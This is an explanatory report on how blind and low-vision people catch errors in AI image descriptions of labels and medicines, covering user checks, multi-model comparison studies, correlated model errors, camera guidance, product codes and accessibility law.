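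### Why nonsense is safer than a plausible mistake

The instruction to chew tablets was easy to reject because the medicine came in a tube. If the AI had said to apply the cream four times a day when the label said twice, the user could not have caught the error by touch or common sense.

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports similar examples from interviews with 26 blind people in autumn 2023. Participants automatically corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" and "Heetos" to "Cheetos". But when Seeing AI read "10/01" on some paperwork as a deadline of 1 October instead of 10 January, the answer sounded reasonable.

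A more accurate model could leave users with more undetected errors if its errors are more plausible. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and users catch 80 of them, leaving 20 undetected. If a newer model makes only 40 errors in 1,000 answers but users catch just 10 of them, 30 go undetected.

### What each check can catch

Most users don't check every answer. In the talk *From Practice to Perception*, Das reports that participants in Adnin and Das's interviews checked answers only when the subject was financial, medical or professional, or when an answer "seems fishy". Someone asking whether a familiar snack contains a new allergen might not think of the question as medical or find the answer suspicious, and so might not check it.

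Touch, sound and smell can help users identify objects. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another was told that a package was possibly an ice pop, but could feel that it was corn on the cob. Smell could distinguish peppermint from grapefruit. But none of these senses can reveal a dose or an expiry date, and a low-sodium soup probably sounds and smells much like the regular version.

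Users can draw on what they already know to catch errors that their senses miss. One person realised that Be My AI was wrong about the drinks in a familiar bar because it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people for *More Than Just Access* and found that checking was easiest when participants already knew the subject. The researchers point out that users therefore have the least to go on when they most need the information.

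Repeating a question, especially in a new conversation, can reveal an unstable answer but not an error that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on difficult text questions by sampling many answers to each. In one set of results, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those were wrong.

Users can sometimes catch an error by asking about the evidence for an answer instead of the answer itself. One of Das's interviewees asked Be My AI whether it was sure that a dog was a Rottweiler, and it insisted that it was. When he told it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, it replied that it wasn't sure. In a study of *ADCanvas* (2026), a tool that helps BLV people write audio descriptions, the AI told a participant that two cakes in a video had been baked in a microwave. He asked whether a microwave appeared at that point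 in the video and learned that it did not. Someone checking a label could similarly ask whether the ingredient list is in view. The answer can still be wrong, and questioning can make a model abandon a correct answer, as happened with the ruby grapefruit spray.

A second app may catch a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily show which app is right. When one participant photographed a room, TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave conflicting answers about whether an object was a clock or a hat. Another participant doubted Be My AI's description of the buttons on a grill but could not use Seeing AI to check, because the buttons had symbols instead of text. Two apps may also share a weakness. Be My AI and ChatGPT both use OpenAI models, and no app can read a nutrition panel that is outside the photo.

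Some users check answers without going back to the photo. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number on an office phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor instead. Another searched online for unfamiliar brand names that Seeing AI gave, though a search can confirm only that a brand exists, not that it is the one on the package.

A sighted person can catch the widest range of errors, including a wrong dose that sounds plausible. People also misread labels, but the user can ask them to look again, and they may say they are unsure. The drawbacks are delay, dependence and loss of privacy. In the AFB survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would do so if the tool shared the images with a technology company.

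### Why omissions escape these checks

Most of these checks start with a statement in the answer. If the answer includes "200 mg", the user can ask again or show someone the package. If it leaves out an allergen warning, the user has no statement to question. Omissions can also leave a user not knowing where to write on a form, even if the AI reads every word aloud. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants found that Seeing AI read the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the box, and skipped the blank spaces on forms.

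A blind user who asks only about the sodium in a can of soup may not learn about an unexpected warning on the label. To find it, he would need to ask a broader question, such as "What warnings are on this side, and which sides have I not shown you?" Even then, the model might miss the warning, and so could a sighted helper who checks only the sodium.

### Nine descriptions of one photo

Comparing apps by hand takes time. For *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) built a system that automates the comparison. It sends the same photo and question three times to each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), producing nine descriptions.

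Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits these descriptions into single facts and groups the ones about the same detail. It then writes a combined description that keeps the differences. In one example, a coffee table has a top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)" because the top was marble in five descriptions, glass in three and wood in one. Users can replace the percentages with model names or phrases such as "poorly supported", or turn them off. The system also writes a shorter summary with separate headings for agreements, disagreements, and details that came from only one model.

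The researchers tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people who had used AI descriptions before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. The researchers chose nine difficult images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as maps and charts, three were poor photos, and three called for subjective judgement, such as whether a room's decor went together.

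Each participant saw three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined description and summary. Each format covered one image of each kind, and the researchers varied which images went with which format. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything incorrect, speculative or subjective. They then rated how reliable the description seemed.

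| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the new system as with a single description. That figure includes opinions and false alarms, but correct detections of false or speculative claims rose about as much, from 18 to 91. Participants flagged significantly more claims with either format that used nine descriptions, the list or the summary, than with the single description. The two formats did not differ significantly in flags, so the benefit may come mainly from having several descriptions. But the summary was easier to use. Eleven participants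 ranked it first, and 13 found the list too much to process.

Nine descriptions can also contain more false claims than one, and the totals do not show what share of them participants caught. The researchers had told participants to look for unreliable claims, which people rarely do when they just want to know what is in a bottle. Because all the images were difficult, the study can't show whether the system would make people distrust good descriptions of easy photos.

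Comparing answers from several models sometimes made participants distrust correct details. One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some models had included it. A detail that only one model mentions may be invented, or the others may have left it out.

This makes the system useful for finding omissions, as long as at least one model reports the missing fact. With a single description, 13 of the 24 flags were about a lack of detail. One participant complained that the description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, which were "actually what I want". If all nine descriptions had left them out, comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

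### When models agree on the wrong answer

Participants given the combined description and summary based 112 of their 118 flags on inconsistencies, so they would probably miss an error that all the models made. One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure".

Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors tended to match.

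Suppose two models each misread a dose 20% of the time. If their errors were independent and their answers matched a third of the time when both were wrong, only about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. But if the second model were wrong in 75% of the cases where the first was, and their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, that figure would be about 11%. Agreement would still make an error less likely than the 20% for one model alone, but by much less.

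Comparing answers from more models may not catch errors the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. These were text questions, so the figures may not apply to photos. Photos can also cause shared errors, since glare that makes an 8 look like a 3 can mislead every model that receives the picture.

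Disagreement between models is a stronger reason to doubt an answer than agreement is to trust it. For *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), researchers trained several models to mark false passages in answers about images and combined their votes. This method ranked first in three of the four languages in a competition, and the models tended to disagree where human annotators did. If two models read different doses for a medicine, the user has good reason to stop and check before taking it.

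### Arguing with the app

Blind users also try to correct AI directly. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked Be My AI about a photo taken on a nature trail, and it described the participant's white cane as a hiking pole. The participant asked whether the object was a hiking pole, a blind cane or a white cane, but Be My AI gave the same answer. The participant who had received the wrong extension number told the app about the mistake, and it apologised.

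Neither reaction reliably shows who is right, and an apology doesn't give the user the right extension number. The participant who received an apology hoped the feedback would improve the app, but correcting the model in a chat does not necessarily change how it answers other people.

Participants disagreed about what would help. Some wanted the app to state its confidence so they would know when to find a human reader. One objected that an app can't measure its accuracy without the original document to compare against. Several wanted an easy way to report errors, but another, who used Seeing AI constantly, said being asked for feedback after every scan would be maddening.

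### Who should do the checking

Every check so far adds to the user's work. Alharbi and colleagues describe checking as a skill blind people have developed, but question whether blind people should have to do it. One participant said that giving feedback takes a lot of mental energy and that companies should pay for it.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed the AI's minor errors on their own camera work or lighting. Because they could not see the image, they could not tell whether the photo or the model had caused the error. Someone who blames the photo may keep retaking it when the model is the problem.

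Using AI only when little is at stake doesn't remove the burden. Dey and colleagues point out that this requires users to know in advance which answers will matter.

Blind people may still want better ways to check answers. All 15 participants in the comparison experiment said they would use the system again, for tasks such as following a tornado's path. A quick comparison can also save someone from having to call a relative. The objection is strongest when developers rely on users to catch errors that the software could have caught.

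Dey and colleagues suggest a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, turned on either by the user or automatically based on context. An assistant could also show where an answer came from, but this helps only if the user can inspect the source. The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) links its answers to parts of a document, but its developers acknowledge they have not shown that these links are a practical way for a blind reader to check the answers.

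For a medicine label, an app could read the dose several times before answering and ask for another photo if the readings differed. The user would not have to compare anything, but the app would still miss an error that appeared in every reading.

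## Camera guidance and product codes as routes to the label

Checking an answer does little good if the photo didn't capture the text. Camera guidance tries to prevent that by telling the user how to move the phone or the package. A product code, such as a barcode, lets the app fetch the information from a database instead of reading it from the label.

In the ten-day study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, Be My AI users wanted better camera advice, and one wanted a product database so that users could ask many questions "without taking several pictures".

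### How software can steer a camera

Framing seems to be the main difficulty. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), nine of 12 blind participants found framing challenging, while two mentioned lighting and two mentioned keeping the camera steady.

In object-aware guidance, a detector draws a box around the package in each video frame. The software compares the center of the box with the center of the frame to determine which way the phone should move, and uses the size of the box to determine whether the phone should move closer. It can also estimate focus from how sharp the edges in the picture are, since blur softens them. It then speaks one correction and checks the next frame.

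*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for blind people who photograph things to sell online. Every 100 milliseconds it locates the item on a three-by-three grid and announces the position. The user taps to take the photo once the item is centred, and can then ask GPT-4o mini whether a label is visible.

Four blind or low-vision people tried the prototype. With it, their items were 46 pixels from the centre of the photo, compared with 123 with Seeing AI and 127 with an iPad's ordinary camera. The prototype scored 73 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and Seeing AI scored 70, a difference that means little with four people.

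A can may be centred in the camera frame and still have its nutrition panel facing away. To help users read labels, the software would have to detect the panel as well as the package, and tell the user to turn the can when the panel is out of view.

The wording of a correction also matters, because "left" can mean that the phone should move either way. Seeing AI's document mode names the edges of the page that are in view. If it announces the top left corner, the rest of the page lies to the right, so the user has to move the phone right. But if an app says that a can is on the left of the frame, the user has to move the phone left. One of the people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had worked out the rule for documents, but others found the mode frustrating, partly because it did not tell them how far to move. An instruction such as "Move the phone a hand's width to the right" would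 solve both problems.

Curved labels need more precise aim than flat ones. A typical soup can is about 67 mm across and 210 mm around, so a panel 50 mm wide covers about 86 degrees of it. If the panel faces the camera squarely, letters at its edges appear at about 73% of their normal width. If the can is turned 30 degrees from that position, letters at the far edge shrink to about 30%, but the detector would still report that the can is centred.

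### Guided Vision in Gemini Live

Google launched Guided Vision on 1 October 2026. Google's *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) had previewed it a month earlier, giving the fine print on a food label as an example of what it could help with. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* also mentions audio cues for reading a small label.

Guided Vision works on phones with Android 9 or later wherever Gemini Live is available. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) reports that Google's help page describes the feature as "rolling out slowly over time" and that the launch post does not mention iPhones.

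*Apps that make a difference*, by the British sight-loss charity Sight Support West, warned that people usually needed some sight to find the button that opens Gemini Live and to aim the camera. Users can now turn on Guided Vision from TalkBack, which should help with the button, and the spoken corrections should help with aiming. Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* describes an earlier use of such corrections in Guided Frame, which tells Pixel owners how to tilt or pan for a selfie and then takes the picture.

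Blind people tested Guided Vision before its release. In July 2025, the National Federation of the Blind's magazine described a pilot of an AI interpreter by Aira and Google with a small number of users (Braille Monitor, 2025). Keverenge reported that more than 1,000 members of Aira's tester network had taken part by the launch. According to Digital Matters, Google also tested with blind and low-vision communities in countries including India, Brazil and Japan.

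Google's September announcement gives no error rate, and no independent study of Guided Vision with blind users appears to have been published. The thousand testers could report that a correction was confusing, but most of them could not see whether a sodium figure was right. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* says that a professional oversaw sessions live when testers used an earlier prototype. That person could catch a misread number, but people using Guided Vision at home have no such oversight.

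The published examples of corrections are all instructions to move the phone. That works for a menu on a table, but to read a panel on the back of a can, the user needs to turn the can. A test should check whether Guided Vision gives that instruction.

Kay warns in a footnote that the feature can make mistakes, is not intended as a medical device or mobility aid, and should not be used for navigation or detecting obstacles. Unlike Be My Eyes' warning, the footnote does not mention medicine labels or doses. It also has no separate caution for people with allergies, although reading food labels is an advertised use.

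### Finding the can on a shelf

In a shop, the man with the soup can would have to find the can before he could read its label. In 2026, CBS News' *NYU Langone researchers build AI-powered tools to improve accessibility for blind people* covered apps for grocery shopping and the subway. *A Multimodal Assistive System for Product Localization and Retrieval* (Ruan, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from New York University, gives results for a shopping system, though it may not be the one CBS covered.

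The shopper wears a camera on a backpack strap and names the brand and product they want. The system looks for a reference picture in Open Food Facts, a public database that anyone can add to, and compares it with the packages on the shelf. It first gives directions relative to the shopper's torso. When a hand comes into view, it switches to beeps that indicate where the product is relative to the index fingertip. If the shopper touches the wrong item, a multimodal model gives a correction such as "two products to the left". Be My AI users had wanted these kinds of directions.

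The spoken directions were accurate up to 94.4% of the time, and the corrections were accurate more than 86% of the time with the best models. The tests used a laboratory shelf with 18 products and constant lighting. The researchers have not yet tested the system with blind shoppers.

The system could also confuse versions of the same product. Its matching score gives 70% of the weight to overall appearance and 30% to colour, and the middle of the package counts for 40% of the colour score. Suppose a low-sodium can differs from the regular one only in a coloured band across the middle. If the overall similarity is 0.95 and the colour similarity of the band is 0.5, the colour score is 0.8 and the wrong can scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.91. The correct can would score higher if both were in view, but if only the wrong one were in stock, its score would be far above the 0.5 that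 the system requires to keep tracking a product.

### What a code can retrieve

Different versions of a soup normally have different barcodes, so a scan should distinguish them. A scanner also rejects most misreadings. In a 12-digit American barcode, three times the sum of the digits in odd positions, plus the sum of the others, must be a multiple of 10. Misreading one digit always breaks this rule, because it changes the total by an amount that isn't a multiple of 10. Printed nutrition facts have no such check to flag the error when a model reads 480 mg as 430 mg.

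A barcode contains only a number, so the app has to find the matching record. Seeing AI's product channel uses beeps to guide the user to the barcode, then speaks the product's name and, when available, information from the package. For many products, only the name may be available. Haleon, which makes Sensodyne toothpaste and Centrum vitamins, worked with Microsoft in 2022 to supply fuller label information for more than 1,500 of its products in the United States and Britain.

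A barcode is small and flat, so it is impossible to find by touch. NaviLens codes, which are grids of coloured squares, are easier for a phone to detect. Kellogg's tried them on Coco Pops boxes in Britain in 2020 and later extended them to its other cereals in Europe. A phone can detect the code from about three metres away without careful aim and read out the ingredients and allergens. This works only if the manufacturer has printed a code on the package and the code is facing the phone.

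With a talking prescription label such as ScripTalk, the pharmacy attaches an electronic tag to the container, and a reader or phone held close to it speaks the drug's name, the directions and other label information. Unlike a barcode printed at the factory, the tag can include the dose prescribed for that patient. The system works only if the pharmacy offers it and attaches the right tag each time.

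Coverage is the main weakness of databases. Ruan and colleagues put Open Food Facts at over four million entries from more than 150 countries, but that total does not show what share of the cans in a particular shop have an entry, or how many entries include sodium. When they tested the database, they counted finding the right product as a failure if the entry had no usable picture.

A product record can also be out of date. If a manufacturer changes a recipe slightly but keeps the same barcode, a database maintained by volunteers may still list the old sodium figure. Ordinary product records also don't include details that vary from can to can, such as the expiry date.

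Units can cause errors even when the product record is correct. European labels list salt instead of sodium, usually per 100 g, and calculate it as 2.5 times the sodium. The 480 mg of sodium in a serving of soup is therefore equivalent to 1.2 g of salt. If a serving is 240 g, the European record would list 0.5 g of salt per 100 g. An assistant would be wrong to read this out as the sodium per serving.

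### The sodium figure by each route

| Route | What the man does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera guidance | Turns the can until the app finds the nutrition panel, then asks about sodium | The app does not tell him to turn it, the curve or glare hides the number, or the model misreads it |
| Barcode | Turns the can until the app scans the code, then listens to the record | He cannot find the code, the record has no sodium figure, or the figure is old |
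| Accessible printed code | Points the phone towards the can and chooses nutrition | The can has no such code, or the manufacturer's data is old |

For this can, trying the barcode first makes sense because he may not need to find the panel. If the record has no sodium figure, the app can switch to guiding the camera. An app could also use both methods and alert him when the figures differ. A database entry is unlikely to contain the same error as a model's misreading of the label, so a match between the two would be better evidence than a match between two models' readings.

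If the camera's reading of the label and the product-code record disagree about an allergen, a blind user should treat the food as unsafe until someone has checked the can itself. Even if the record lists no nuts, the manufacturer may have added a warning since the record was made.

### What the law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires food manufacturers to put nutrition or allergen information on packages in a form that blind people can read. American rules specify the content and type size of the printed nutrition panel but do not require Braille or an accessible code. The EU's Regulation 1169/2011 requires lower-case letters at least 1.2 mm high on most packages, which helps people with some sight and perhaps makes the text easier to read with a camera.

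The Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops to communicate effectively with blind customers, but its regulations do not require them to stock accessible versions of goods. The Justice Department's guidance says a shop does not need Braille price tags if its staff will read prices aloud on request. A customer might get the sodium figure the same way, but only while in the shop.

The EU has a stronger rule for medicines. Article 56a of Directive 2001/83/EC requires the medicine's name in Braille on the packaging. The company must also provide the leaflet in formats suitable for blind and partially sighted people when patients' organisations ask for it. The Braille can prevent someone from taking the wrong box, but it does not have to include the directions or expiry date, and it does not help blind people who cannot read it.

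In the United States, Section 904 of the 2012 Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act called for best practices on accessible prescription labels. The resulting advice covers Braille, large print and talking labels, but the Act makes it voluntary. Disability law still requires pharmacies to communicate effectively, though they have considerable choice in how they do so.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers online shops, except those run by very small businesses, but it does not cover food packaging. EU food law requires online sellers to provide most of the mandatory label information before a customer buys. A blind shopper in the EU may therefore find a canned soup's salt content more reliably on a supermarket's website than on the can.
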